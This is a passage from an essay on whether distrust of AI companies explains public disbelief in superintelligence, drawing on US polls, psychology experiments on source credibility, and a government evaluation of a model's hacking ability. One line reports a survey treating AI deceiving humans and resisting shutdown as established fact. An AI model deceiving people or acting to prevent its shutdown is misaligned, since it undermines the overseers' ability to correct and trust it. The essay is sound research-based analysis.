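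Public opinion may have moved less in September than the headlines suggested. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, with a margin of error of three points. Pew Research Center (2026) had found in June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier, so most of the people Coxon and Hubinger were warning were already worried.

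### Whether superintelligence will come, and when

YouGov's April survey also asked more directly about belief, with a question on how likely AI is to "eventually become more intelligent than people". Ten percent said it already is, 20% said this was very likely and 24% somewhat likely. Thirteen percent thought it not very likely, 14% not likely at all, and 19% were not sure. So 54% accept something like the claim that superintelligence is possible, and only about one in seven firmly rejects it. Since only 45% were concerned about human extinction, at least 9% of Americans think AI is already more intelligent than people or probably will be, but are not concerned that it will end the human race.

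YouGov did not define "more intelligent", so the 10% who think AI is already more intelligent than people may have in mind how quickly a chatbot answers a question about tax law. They are unlikely to mean that AI outdoes the best humans in nearly every field.

In the same survey, YouGov came closer to Bostrom's definition by also asking how capable AI would be in ten years at 22 tasks, compared with people who do them professionally. 9% thought it would be much better at scientific research, and 4% thought it would be much better at running a business. Bostrom's definition requires AI to be much better than the best people at scientific work, among other things, so at most about 9% of Americans could have expected superintelligence within ten years.

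In fact, the public expects surprisingly little progress of any kind. YouGov also asked how AI compares with professionals now, and the answers were much the same:

| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
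| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

Each person answered for 15 of the tasks, chosen at random, so small differences between the columns are not meaningful. But the differences would be large if people expected anything like the progress that AI companies forecast. Far more Americans seem to doubt that superintelligence is near than doubt that it is possible.

The public also tends to expect slower progress than experts do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the two groups' forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Where the forecasts differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Yet in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

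A low opinion of today's AI doesn't explain all of this caution. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a survey of 1,004 registered voters, taken around the beginning of March 2026. Fifty-three percent said AI was not very useful or not at all useful in their daily lives, but 87% thought it would change the way we live a lot or somewhat in the next few years. At least 40% therefore expected AI to change how we live even though they found little or no use for it themselves.

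### How the wording changes the number of doubters

A poll reported by Android Central seems to contradict YouGov's. It found that 61% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep getting better but "never surpass human intelligence". That figure may overstate public scepticism, because 63% also said AI was likely to become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. At least 24% therefore agreed with both statements.

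It is hard to see how an AI could be too intellectually advanced to control without surpassing human intelligence in some way. Some of these people may have meant only that each outcome was a real possibility. Others probably agreed because, as survey researchers have long known, people tend to accept whatever statement is put to them, especially on subjects they have not thought about much. The statement in the Android Central poll also began by saying that AI would continue to improve, which almost everyone accepts. YouGov's question did not ask people to agree with a statement, and 27% rather than 61% took the sceptical side.

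YouGov has asked another version of the question since 2021, as recorded by Our World in Data. People choose the statement they most agree with from a list that includes "Robots will never be able to develop higher levels of intelligence than humans". This is a fairly good question about possibility because it is about what robots will be able to do, rather than what they will do by some date. The word "robots" is a weakness, though, because someone who pictures a machine carrying boxes in a warehouse may choose "never" even if she expects software to become very capable.

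The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey with a much more careful definition. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 American adults, who first read a description of "Superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Sixty-seven percent expected somebody to develop it, 23% expected something to prevent it and 11% were not sure.

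The description may have influenced these answers. It told respondents that Meta and OpenAI intended to build such systems, that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts, and that critics warn of extreme risks. A respondent who had never thought about superintelligence would have learned from the survey that large companies and many researchers took it seriously, so Bryson Gillette measured people's belief after giving them testimony.

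The 23% include people who expect the government to stop superhuman AI as well as people who expect technical obstacles, so not all of them doubt that superintelligence is possible. When Bryson Gillette instead asked when superhuman AI would arrive, very few people chose "never", though they expected it to take much longer than AI that matches experts.

Surveys that ask when superintelligence will arrive can also mislead by leaving out people who answer "never". Suppose that 30 people out of 100 say "never", and the other 70 give dates with a median of ten years from now. A pollster who leaves out the 30 will report that the public expects superintelligence in ten years, even though only 35 of the 100 expect it by then. The median becomes more misleading as more people say "never", because it describes only the people who gave a date. The share who said "never" is therefore worth checking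 whenever a survey reports a surprisingly early date.

People's opinions of AI's intelligence also depend on whom they are comparing it with. YouGov found that more Americans say AI is better at thinking than humans than say it is worse, by 4 points. The margin grows to 13 points when the comparison is with Democrats and 15 when it is with Republicans. AI's abilities cannot explain these differences, since Democrats and Republicans are all human. Supporters of each party were much more likely to say that AI is smarter than the other party than to say it is smarter than their own. This is a clear case of motivated answers, though many people were probably insulting the other party rather than reporting what they believed.

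### What people mean by trust

Source discounting concerns whether a speaker's claims are likely to be true, which polls usually don't ask about. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the latest of its annual surveys with Bentley University, reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. That question is about conduct, so a person could answer "not at all" either because she thinks businesses are exaggerating what AI can do or because she believes them and expects them to dismiss half their staff.

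Other pollsters ask about trust in AI itself. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all. When YouGov asked about specific tasks in April, 47% trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions. Someone who trusts AI's facts but not its ethics may well think that it is becoming dangerously capable.

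The February survey also found that most Americans think companies are investing too much in AI. This could mean that people expect the investment to fail, perhaps because they see superintelligence as a sales pitch, but it could equally mean that they expect it to succeed and do not want it to. Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% of Americans worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. This result is easier to interpret, because people with this worry must think that AI could do serious harm.

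Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. This ended two years of slow improvement, but trust remained above its 2023 and 2024 levels. It fell more among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

Young adults seem to have come to expect more from AI as they lost trust, which is the opposite of what we would see if distrust made people dismiss what companies say about AI's power. Over the same year, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the next ten years rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who think it does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. Expecting job losses does not require much faith in the technology, since a firm might replace its staff with a chatbot that does the work badly, but it is not what we would expect from people who had decided that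 AI was all hype.

Gallup also found that the share of Americans who say AI is worse than people has fallen by 5 to 7 percentage points since 2023 for each of three tasks: driving, giving financial advice and giving medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now say AI is about as good as people, not better. On every task Gallup asked about in both years, people who thought AI was worse still outnumbered those who thought it was better.

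The survey for the Future of Life Institute asked people whose guidance on AI safety they trusted most. They favoured AI researchers at universities, international bodies, AI researchers at non-profit organisations and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, people preferred international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations to technology companies, which came fourth.

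We would expect this ranking if people discounted sources sensibly, because university researchers usually have less to gain from exaggeration than executives do. But people could also prefer professors because they like them better or assume they are more critical of AI. The ranking is also only about safety advice. Someone who wants a professor's opinion on whether AI is safe might still ask an OpenAI engineer how soon AI will be able to do something new.

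### Democrats and Republicans

Supporters of the American political parties offer a rough test, because they now differ in how much they trust AI companies. Axios (2026), which ranks companies' reputations in a yearly poll with Harris, reports that OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia and Meta. Gallup likewise found that Republicans were the most trusting group, with 35% trusting businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 41%.

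This difference in trust does not come with a similar difference in belief. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 65% of Democrats, 67% of Republicans and 71% of independents expected somebody to develop superhuman AI. In YouGov's April survey, 45% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans described themselves as sceptical about advances in AI. Yet 62% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought AI would affect society a lot. People who call themselves sceptical about AI often seem to mean that they disapprove of it.

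The parties differ more over danger, but not always in the same direction. In early March, Fox News found that 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Republicans trust AI companies more than Democrats do, yet they were among the most concerned, at 58%, as were 61% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement.

The pollster Public First asked 2,064 adults about extinction for Politico between 13 and 15 September, a few days after Coxon resigned. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's headline figure, which combines three answers. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives them separately, with the results for people who voted for Kamala Harris and for Donald Trump in 2024:

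| Risk that AI will destroy humanity | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 20% | 26% | 17% |
| Moderate | 26% | 29% | 27% |
| Total | 63% | 72% | 61% |

The 63% of adults who saw at least a moderate risk may include many who consider it quite unlikely, since only 37% called the risk significant or greater. Harris voters were 11 points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk, mostly because more of them called it significant. The two groups chose the other answers in that total at almost the same rates. Trump voters were interviewed at about the time Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and 61% of them still saw at least a moderate risk. Many had probably not heard his remark, so this result doesn't show that such remarks have no effect.

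The gap over policy was wider. According to The Blaze, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause in AI development. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* describes an October Associated Press-NORC poll in which about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. People who agree about how likely a disaster is can disagree about slowing down, because their views also depend on concerns about jobs and China and on how much they trust a government to enforce the rules.

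Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press, said his main concern about AI was that it would take jobs, including his own. He said he could picture driverless trucks running up and down the motorway at all hours. He also mentioned *The Terminator* and said he did not know where AI would end up. The theory that threatened workers persuade themselves AI is useless would predict a different answer. One truck driver can't refute it, but researchers could test it by surveying drivers and people in safer jobs and comparing what they expect from driverless trucks.

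### Countries

The AI Index reports a pattern across countries that at first seems to give more support to the idea that trust and belief go together. It uses a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, carried out by the polling company Ipsos in spring 2025. In Singapore, 81% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, followed by 76% in Indonesia, 73% in Malaysia and 70% in Thailand. In all four, more than 80% expected AI products to change their lives profoundly in the next three to five years, compared with 67% across all the countries surveyed. The United States had the lowest trust of any country surveyed, at 31%.

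This finding has several limits. The survey asked about trust in governments, which did not make the forecasts. A Malaysian who trusts her government may expect AI to change her life because the government is promoting it, or because she uses it at work. People in some countries are also more likely to agree with any survey statement, which would raise both figures even if trust and belief were unrelated. Finally, a person can expect AI to change daily life profoundly, as smartphones did, without expecting superintelligence.

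Across all the countries, 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Since 67% expected profound change, at least 19% expected it without expressing this trust. As in America, many people think AI will be powerful without thinking well of the companies that use it.

Comparisons between countries also depend on wording. Only 31% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. But when Pew asked that spring whether people trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, 44% of Americans said yes and 47% said no. Someone could think the government competent but too beholden to the AI industry to regulate it responsibly.

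### What is missing

The best survey evidence would come from asking the same people whether they believe what AI companies say and when, if ever, they expect superintelligence, then checking whether those who distrust the companies give later dates. None of these polls reports that comparison. Bryson Gillette could make it, since it asked the same 2,000 people whom they trusted on AI safety and when they expected superhuman AI, but its published results compare only groups, not individuals.

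Those groups do not support a simple link between distrust and disbelief. Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI can already do and divided them by their scores, and it also asked them to rate their own knowledge:

| Group | Trust nobody on AI safety | Expect superhuman AI | Expect something to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | about 20% | 67% | 23% |
| High scorers on the test | 26% | 77% | 15% |
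| People who say they know nothing about AI | 31% | 57% | 20% |

Both of the smaller groups are more distrustful than average, but only high scorers are unusually likely to expect superhuman AI. People who say they know nothing about AI are less likely than average to expect it, but no more likely to think that something will prevent it, and almost a quarter of them are unsure. Their distrust seems to go with having no opinion, which is in theory the right response for someone whose only information comes from speakers they don't trust.

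People who view the companies more favourably are, if anything, more doubtful about superhuman AI. Low scorers trust AI executives and engineers as much as university researchers on safety, and 31% of them expect something to prevent superhuman AI. People who describe their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert are also unusually keen on unrestricted development, and 36% of them expect something to prevent superhuman AI.

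These comparisons have two serious weaknesses. First, the test gave people points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and can act to prevent people from shutting it down. People inclined to think AI is powerful would do well on such questions, so it is not surprising that high scorers expect more of it. Second, group percentages do not show whether the same individuals hold both views. The 15% of high scorers who expect something to prevent superhuman AI could all be among the 26% who trust nobody. Distrust and disbelief would then be closely linked within this group, even though its overall figures seem to suggest otherwise.

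One survey did follow the same people over time, though it did not ask about superintelligence. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Between the two interviews, opposition to new data centres in their own area rose by about 12 points, but the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years hardly changed. People can therefore become more opposed to what the industry is building without changing what they expect from AI.

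The Annenberg results also show that opinions about AI are unstable. When the same people answered the same questions four months apart, the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's impact on the country and 0.55 for data centres, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the answers are unrelated. Some people had changed their minds, but others had probably never had a firm opinion.

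If much of the variation in people's answers is noise, distrust and disbelief will seem only loosely related even if they always go together. The highest correlation a researcher should expect between two questions is roughly the square root of the product of their stabilities. For questions as stable as Annenberg's two, that is the square root of 0.64 × 0.55, or about 0.6. A correlation of 0.3 between distrust and late dates would therefore be about half the highest that could be found.

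Even a strong correlation would not show which opinion came first, because some people distrust OpenAI for predicting something they already considered absurd.

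## What experiments show about unwelcome claims and distrusted sources

An experimenter, unlike a pollster, can randomly assign which people receive bad news or which speaker they hear it from. Psychologists have run such experiments since the mid-twentieth century. Few of them are about AI, and most of those measure people's fears or preferences rather than what they expect AI to be able to do.

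### Unwelcome news

Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told students they were testing them for an enzyme deficiency. Each student put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some thought green meant they had the deficiency, and others thought it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Students for whom an unchanged strip was bad news watched it longer before accepting the result. They were also more likely to test themselves again, and they rated the test as less accurate.

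A student who didn't care about the result might have done the same, even though the behaviour looks like motivated scepticism. Suppose she is 95% sure she is healthy, and nine out of ten strips that will turn green do so within 20 seconds. If green means healthy and the strip hasn't changed after 20 seconds, she should still be about 66% sure that she is healthy and has a slow strip, so it makes sense to keep watching. If green means deficient, an unchanged strip leaves her more than 99% sure she is healthy, and she can stop. The experiment shows that people hold bad news to a higher standard, but healthy young people also had reason to find bad news surprising.

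Political arguments raise the same difficulty, because people usually believe the side they are on. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, search their memories for ways to refute them, and then judge them to be weaker. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested this on affirmative action and gun control with two groups of 126 and 136 students. Although they were asked to be even-handed, the students rated arguments for their own side as stronger, thought of objections to the others, and mostly read sources that agreed with them when given a choice. Many ended up with more extreme opinions, especially those who knew most about politics.

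That last result gives reason to doubt that expertise will settle the argument about superintelligence. Someone who knows a lot about language models has more material for refuting any unwelcome claim about them. This would apply equally to Gary Marcus reading Anthropic's claims and an Anthropic engineer reading his. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* supports the idea that both sides of a dispute are prone to this kind of bias. Its participants had to work out from a table of numbers what a study had concluded. Liberals and conservatives both tended to misread the numbers when the right answer went against their views, and both trusted the researchers less for explaining the right answer.

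In *Solution Aversion*, the psychologists Campbell and Kay (2014) came closer to changing what people wanted to be true without changing the claim, by keeping the problem the same and varying the remedy. In one of their four studies, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed policy. According to Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Democrats gave much the same answers either way.

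That is a very large effect, and the researchers said that larger samples would give a clearer picture. Liberals showed a similar pattern to Republicans in another of the four studies, which Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) also describes. The study was about criminals who break into people's homes. Liberals were much more worried about these intruders after reading that gun control would reduce the violence than after reading that it would increase it.

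The Republicans may have disbelieved the temperature forecast because they disliked the carbon tax presented with it, but they may also have distrusted the source, suspecting that whoever made the forecast wanted the tax. Campbell and Kay changed what people stood to lose, and in doing so may also have changed what people thought of the source.

Their design would work well for superintelligence. Researchers could give everyone the same warning about losing control of it, then propose an international ban to some people and a larger American research budget to others. If people who dislike bans find the danger more credible when the proposed remedy is a bigger budget, at least some of their doubt comes from disliking the ban.

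### Distrusted speakers

The best early experiment on sources was about the future of technology. Hovland and Weiss (1951) asked students at Yale, among other things, whether anyone could build a practical atomic-powered submarine at that time, and whether television would close cinemas. The students also rated the trustworthiness of a long list of sources. A few days later they read articles on these questions. The text of each article was the same for everyone, but some students saw it credited to a source that most of them trusted, and others to one that most did not. The submarine article was credited to either J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

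Across four topics, the trusted sources shifted a net 23% of readers towards the article's conclusion, compared with about 7% for the distrusted sources. The gap was widest on atomic submarines, at 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for Pravda. The United States launched an atomic submarine in January 1954. The distrusted source on cinemas, a gossip columnist, did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine.

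On average, students still moved slightly towards what a distrusted source said. This is roughly what the theory recommends for a nearly uninformative speaker, and students did not generally adopt the opposite view. They also learned just as many facts from the sources they distrusted. Four weeks later the trusted sources had lost their advantage, with net shifts of about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that people remember what they have read but forget who said it, which they called a "sleeper effect". If this happens with AI, a reader who dismisses Altman's forecast may find it more plausible a month later without having seen any new evidence.

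Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied statements against interest in 1978. Their participants read a speech by a politician who sided with environmentalists against a business. Some had learned beforehand that the politician or his audience favoured business, and others that he or his audience favoured environmentalists. The speech was more persuasive when it went against what participants expected him to say, because they were more inclined to think the facts had led him to say it.

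Eagly and her colleagues also distinguished two suspicions that people often confuse when they talk about AI companies. A speaker may have a distorted view of the facts, or may know the facts and be unwilling to report them. Readers who suspect an executive of marketing doubt that he is reporting what he knows. Newport thinks the labs are sincere but suspects that their view of the facts is distorted.

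People do less well when they have to decide how much to discount a speaker whose interest they know. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had 147 students guess how much money was in jars of coins. Some of them, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and sent advice to others, who saw the jars only briefly from a distance. The listeners earned more if their guesses were accurate. What the advisers earned depended on the condition:

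| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess by listeners |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess by the listener | about $16 | about $14 |
| A high guess, without the listener's knowledge | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high guess, with the listener's knowledge | about $24 | about $18 |

Telling listeners about the conflict of interest made them warier, but it also made the advisers exaggerate by about another $4, and the listeners' extra caution did not fully offset this. As a result, advisers earned more and listeners earned less than when the conflict was secret. The advisers were behaving like the company head in the cheap-talk example, who adds 20 points once he knows that his listener subtracts 10. They may also have felt entitled to exaggerate because the listeners had been warned.

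In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found evidence for both explanations. They also found a remedy in showing listeners biased and unbiased advice side by side. Disclosure has worked better in some other experiments. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that it works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A doctor with a conflict of interest is seldom lying, and the same is probably true of most people at AI companies.

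These results challenge the usual account of sceptics. If people respond to AI companies as participants responded to advisers with private information about a jar of coins, they believe the companies too much, even when they know that the companies profit from being believed. But the participants did not dislike the advisers, and the advice was not about anything they feared. They also discounted the advice too little when they knew which way it was biased, whereas many people who distrust AI companies are unsure whether the companies are exaggerating the danger or hiding it.

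### Judging what AI can do

Some people misjudge AI even though they distrust no one and have no preferred conclusion. For *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024), researchers measured how hard people found 414 mathematics questions from an international school test, then paid other people to predict how ChatGPT would do. Participants assumed that what is hard for people is hard for a machine. When ChatGPT failed an easy question, they concluded that it would fail harder ones too, which would be a reasonable conclusion about a schoolchild.

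This experiment measured belief in AI capability directly and offered money for accuracy. It offers an explanation, other than motivated reasoning, for a common kind of scepticism. People tend to judge a machine's ability by how hard its tasks are for humans, so someone who watches a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may decide that talk of superintelligence is ridiculous without wanting to reach that conclusion. The same habit leads people to infer too much when a machine succeeds at something very hard for humans. A reader impressed by the Navier–Stokes announcement may assume that the model could also run a small shop.

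The experiments on art seem to offer better evidence of motive. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,708 people, who liked the same artwork less, saw it as less creative and felt less awe when it was labelled as made by AI. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues interpret this as people defending a threatened worldview, which is close to Turing's account of the "heads in the sand" objection.

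Other researchers have repeatedly found the same penalty. *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki et al., 2025) cites several earlier studies in which people appreciated art less if they thought a machine had made it. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments that found the penalty even when people said they could not tell human and AI pictures apart. The experiments also found that human work seemed more creative when it was placed beside work labelled as AI-made.

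Still, I doubt would be the wrong word for much of this.

A person can value the human effort in a painting without doubting that machines can make paintings, just as someone who pays extra for a handmade table knows that factories can make tables. For people who think only humans can be creative, the label is relevant, because if they are right, a machine's picture is less creative than it looks. Their belief may be comforting, but Millet and colleagues did not vary participants' need for comfort. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* notes that the reason these people rate AI art lower remains unknown, and that all the participants came from two Western countries.

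Labels also matter less when people are judging an argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans policy messages written by AI. They told some participants that the author was an AI model, some that it was a human expert, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift, although nearly everyone believed the labels. Participants seem to have judged the arguments on their contents.

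Giving people a reason to distrust a source reduces its persuasiveness more than labelling it does. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans in the winter of 2025–26, researchers warned some participants that chatbots might be biased before they talked to ChatGPT. The strongest warning made the conversation 28% less persuasive than it was for people who received no warning, so most of the effect remained. Neither experiment covered what AI would be able to do in future.

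### Threats to people's jobs and pride

Turing guessed that people resist the idea of thinking machines because they like to feel superior. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested a similar idea, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. About 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various traits are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that machines seem to lack, such as personality and morality.

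This could be wounded pride or a sensible reaction to learning that logic and language are no longer unique to humans. Either way, the readers changed their idea of what makes humans special, and Santoro and Monin did not find that these readers thought less of AI. People can accept that machines will outdo them at intellectual work if they decide that such work was never what made humans special.

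Workers under threat behave in a similar way. According to PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding*, professional graphic designers who read that automation threatened their field became more interested in creativity training than those who read about competition from foreign workers. The comparison is useful because both groups read about a threat and only its source differed. But the researchers measured what the designers wanted to learn, and a designer may choose creativity because she thinks machines will never manage it or because it is the best of several poor options. The illustrator's suspicion that image generators have stopped improving remains untested.

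In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) asked German tax advisers what share of the tasks in their profession machines could take over within ten years. The advisers gave lower figures than experts did. The researchers showed some advisers a public research institute's assessment, and these advisers raised their estimates, though by less for highly skilled jobs like their own than for tax clerks.

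This belief concerns capability and timing, and the people who hold it have work at stake. Their information came from a source with nothing to sell, and they did not reject it. Motivated reasoning would predict their greater reluctance about their own jobs, but tax advisers also know more about tax advice than about a clerk's work, so they have better reason to trust their own opinion of it. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to vary how much the advisers stood to lose. A conference paper from April 2026, *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, comes closer to this by telling people the automation risk of their own jobs, but it measures economic anxiety and support for policies.

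### Forecasts and warnings

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read about different timelines for AI, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the arrival dates given for transformative AI ranged from 2026 to 2060. Readers of the shorter timelines were slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but they hardly changed their minds about when the losses would come, or about whether the government should retrain workers or pay everyone a basic income.

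If people had given these forecasts much weight, a difference of 34 years should have shown up in their own dates. Perhaps they thought that nobody can forecast such things, and so treated the forecasts as almost no evidence. Or perhaps they accepted the date for AI but assumed that firms would take decades to use it. They may also have preferred not to think about it. Menon and Zhang did not vary who was making the forecast, so we cannot use their experiment to distinguish distrustful readers from hopeful ones. It does show that a forecast can make people more worried without changing what they expect.

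Warnings about extinction seem to be more effective, at least at raising fear. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which about 10,800 people in America and Britain were shown headlines about AI. Headlines about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which remained higher than their concern about catastrophe throughout.

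This is the most direct test so far of the claim that talk of superintelligence distracts people from present harms, and it counts against that claim. It doesn't entirely refute O'Sullivan, who was mainly worried about governments, because their time and staff are limited in a way that a reader's concern is not. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes announced the result by contrasting present threats with "sci-fi doom". Her finding is a little more credible because she evidently didn't want to defend the warnings. But she and Gilardi measured concern about danger, not belief that superintelligence is coming.

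Specialists are harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* reports a survey of 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning, who rated their agreement with statements about AI risk before and after a short reading. None of the readings changed their views significantly. The experts may have heard the arguments before, or they may have resisted them. The survey could also have missed a modest effect because so few people were given each reading.

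Campaigners have also tested which messages move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme, while harms closer to home did better. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, which would be motivated resistance, but also that people underestimate exponential growth, which would not be. They measured willingness to act, and people who fully believe in a danger may still do nothing because they cannot see what they could do.

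Messages about agreement among scientists also increased support for AI in two experiments reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI (2026)*. However, supporting AI is different from believing claims about what it can do, and the effect of a consensus message does not show whether people would have listened to one scientist, or to an executive, saying the same thing.

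### An experiment that could separate them

The closest thing to a test of sources for AI risk is a Chinese experiment. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes how 635 adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock post from the social network Weibo about either a visible or an invisible risk from AI. The post was attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Participants reported their trust in science and in AI beforehand, and afterwards rated how credible the post was and how much they feared AI.

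The post had twelve versions, so only about 53 people saw each one. Even with the two kinds of risk combined, each source had about 106 readers, enough to detect only fairly large differences between sources. Zhang did not ask about capability or dates, and did not vary what participants stood to lose.

To separate motive from distrust, researchers could first ask participants how likely superintelligence is by a certain date, using a definition like Bostrom's, and how much they trust an AI executive, a professor and an independent forecaster. A week later, all participants would read the same forecast, attributed at random to one of those three speakers. The researchers would also randomly vary what each participant stands to gain or lose, independently of the speaker, and then repeat the original questions.

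If only distrust matters, people will change their beliefs less after hearing the executive than after hearing the professor, the difference will be largest among those who distrusted executives at the start, and what people stand to gain or lose will have no effect. If only motive matters, the speaker will have no effect, and people with something to lose will change their beliefs less than people who started with the same belief but have something to gain. Researchers should also measure trust again at the end. If the people with something to lose now trust the executive less than the others do, their wish to reject the claim has made them distrust the executive, and a survey would have recorded only the distrust.

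It is hard to give people a reason to dislike a forecast without also giving them evidence for it. Telling a truck driver that AI threatens his job, for example, also tells him that somebody thinks AI can drive trucks. A better method is to assign the stakes by coin toss. Participants who get heads receive $50 if an AI model passes some difficult test by the end of the year, and those who get tails receive $50 if no model does. The coin toss gives participants no information about AI, so any difference between the two groups in how likely they think a pass is must come from what they hope for. However, $50 is a much weaker motive than a career, and the test would have to be something nearer than superintelligence, or nobody in the heads group would expect to be paid. Finding a difference between the groups would therefore be more informative than finding none.

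The experiment would also have to be large. Researchers need about 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small but respectable for a single message. To detect a difference of that size in the speaker's effect on people with different stakes, they need about 800 people for each combination of speaker and stakes, or some 3,200 for two speakers and two levels of stakes. Hoes and Gilardi recruited three times that total.

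Hovland and Weiss used most of this design in 1951. They measured students' opinions and trust in the sources, waited a few days, and then varied the speaker. They did not vary the stakes, which were low for Yale students reading about an atomic submarine. No known experiment has applied the full design to superintelligence.

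## How company claims and sceptics' predictions have turned out

Anyone who discounts what AI companies say is guessing how often the companies are right. By December 2026 it was possible to check that guess roughly, because outsiders had tested several company claims about existing systems, and a few forecasts by company leaders and sceptics had reached their deadlines.

### Confirmed: hacking and the Riemann hypothesis

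When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model was too good at breaking into computers for general release. People who see such warnings as advertising had obvious reason to suspect this one. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tracked AI's hacking abilities since 2023, ran its own tests.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting security flaws. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The institute also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. On average, Mythos Preview completed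 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems.

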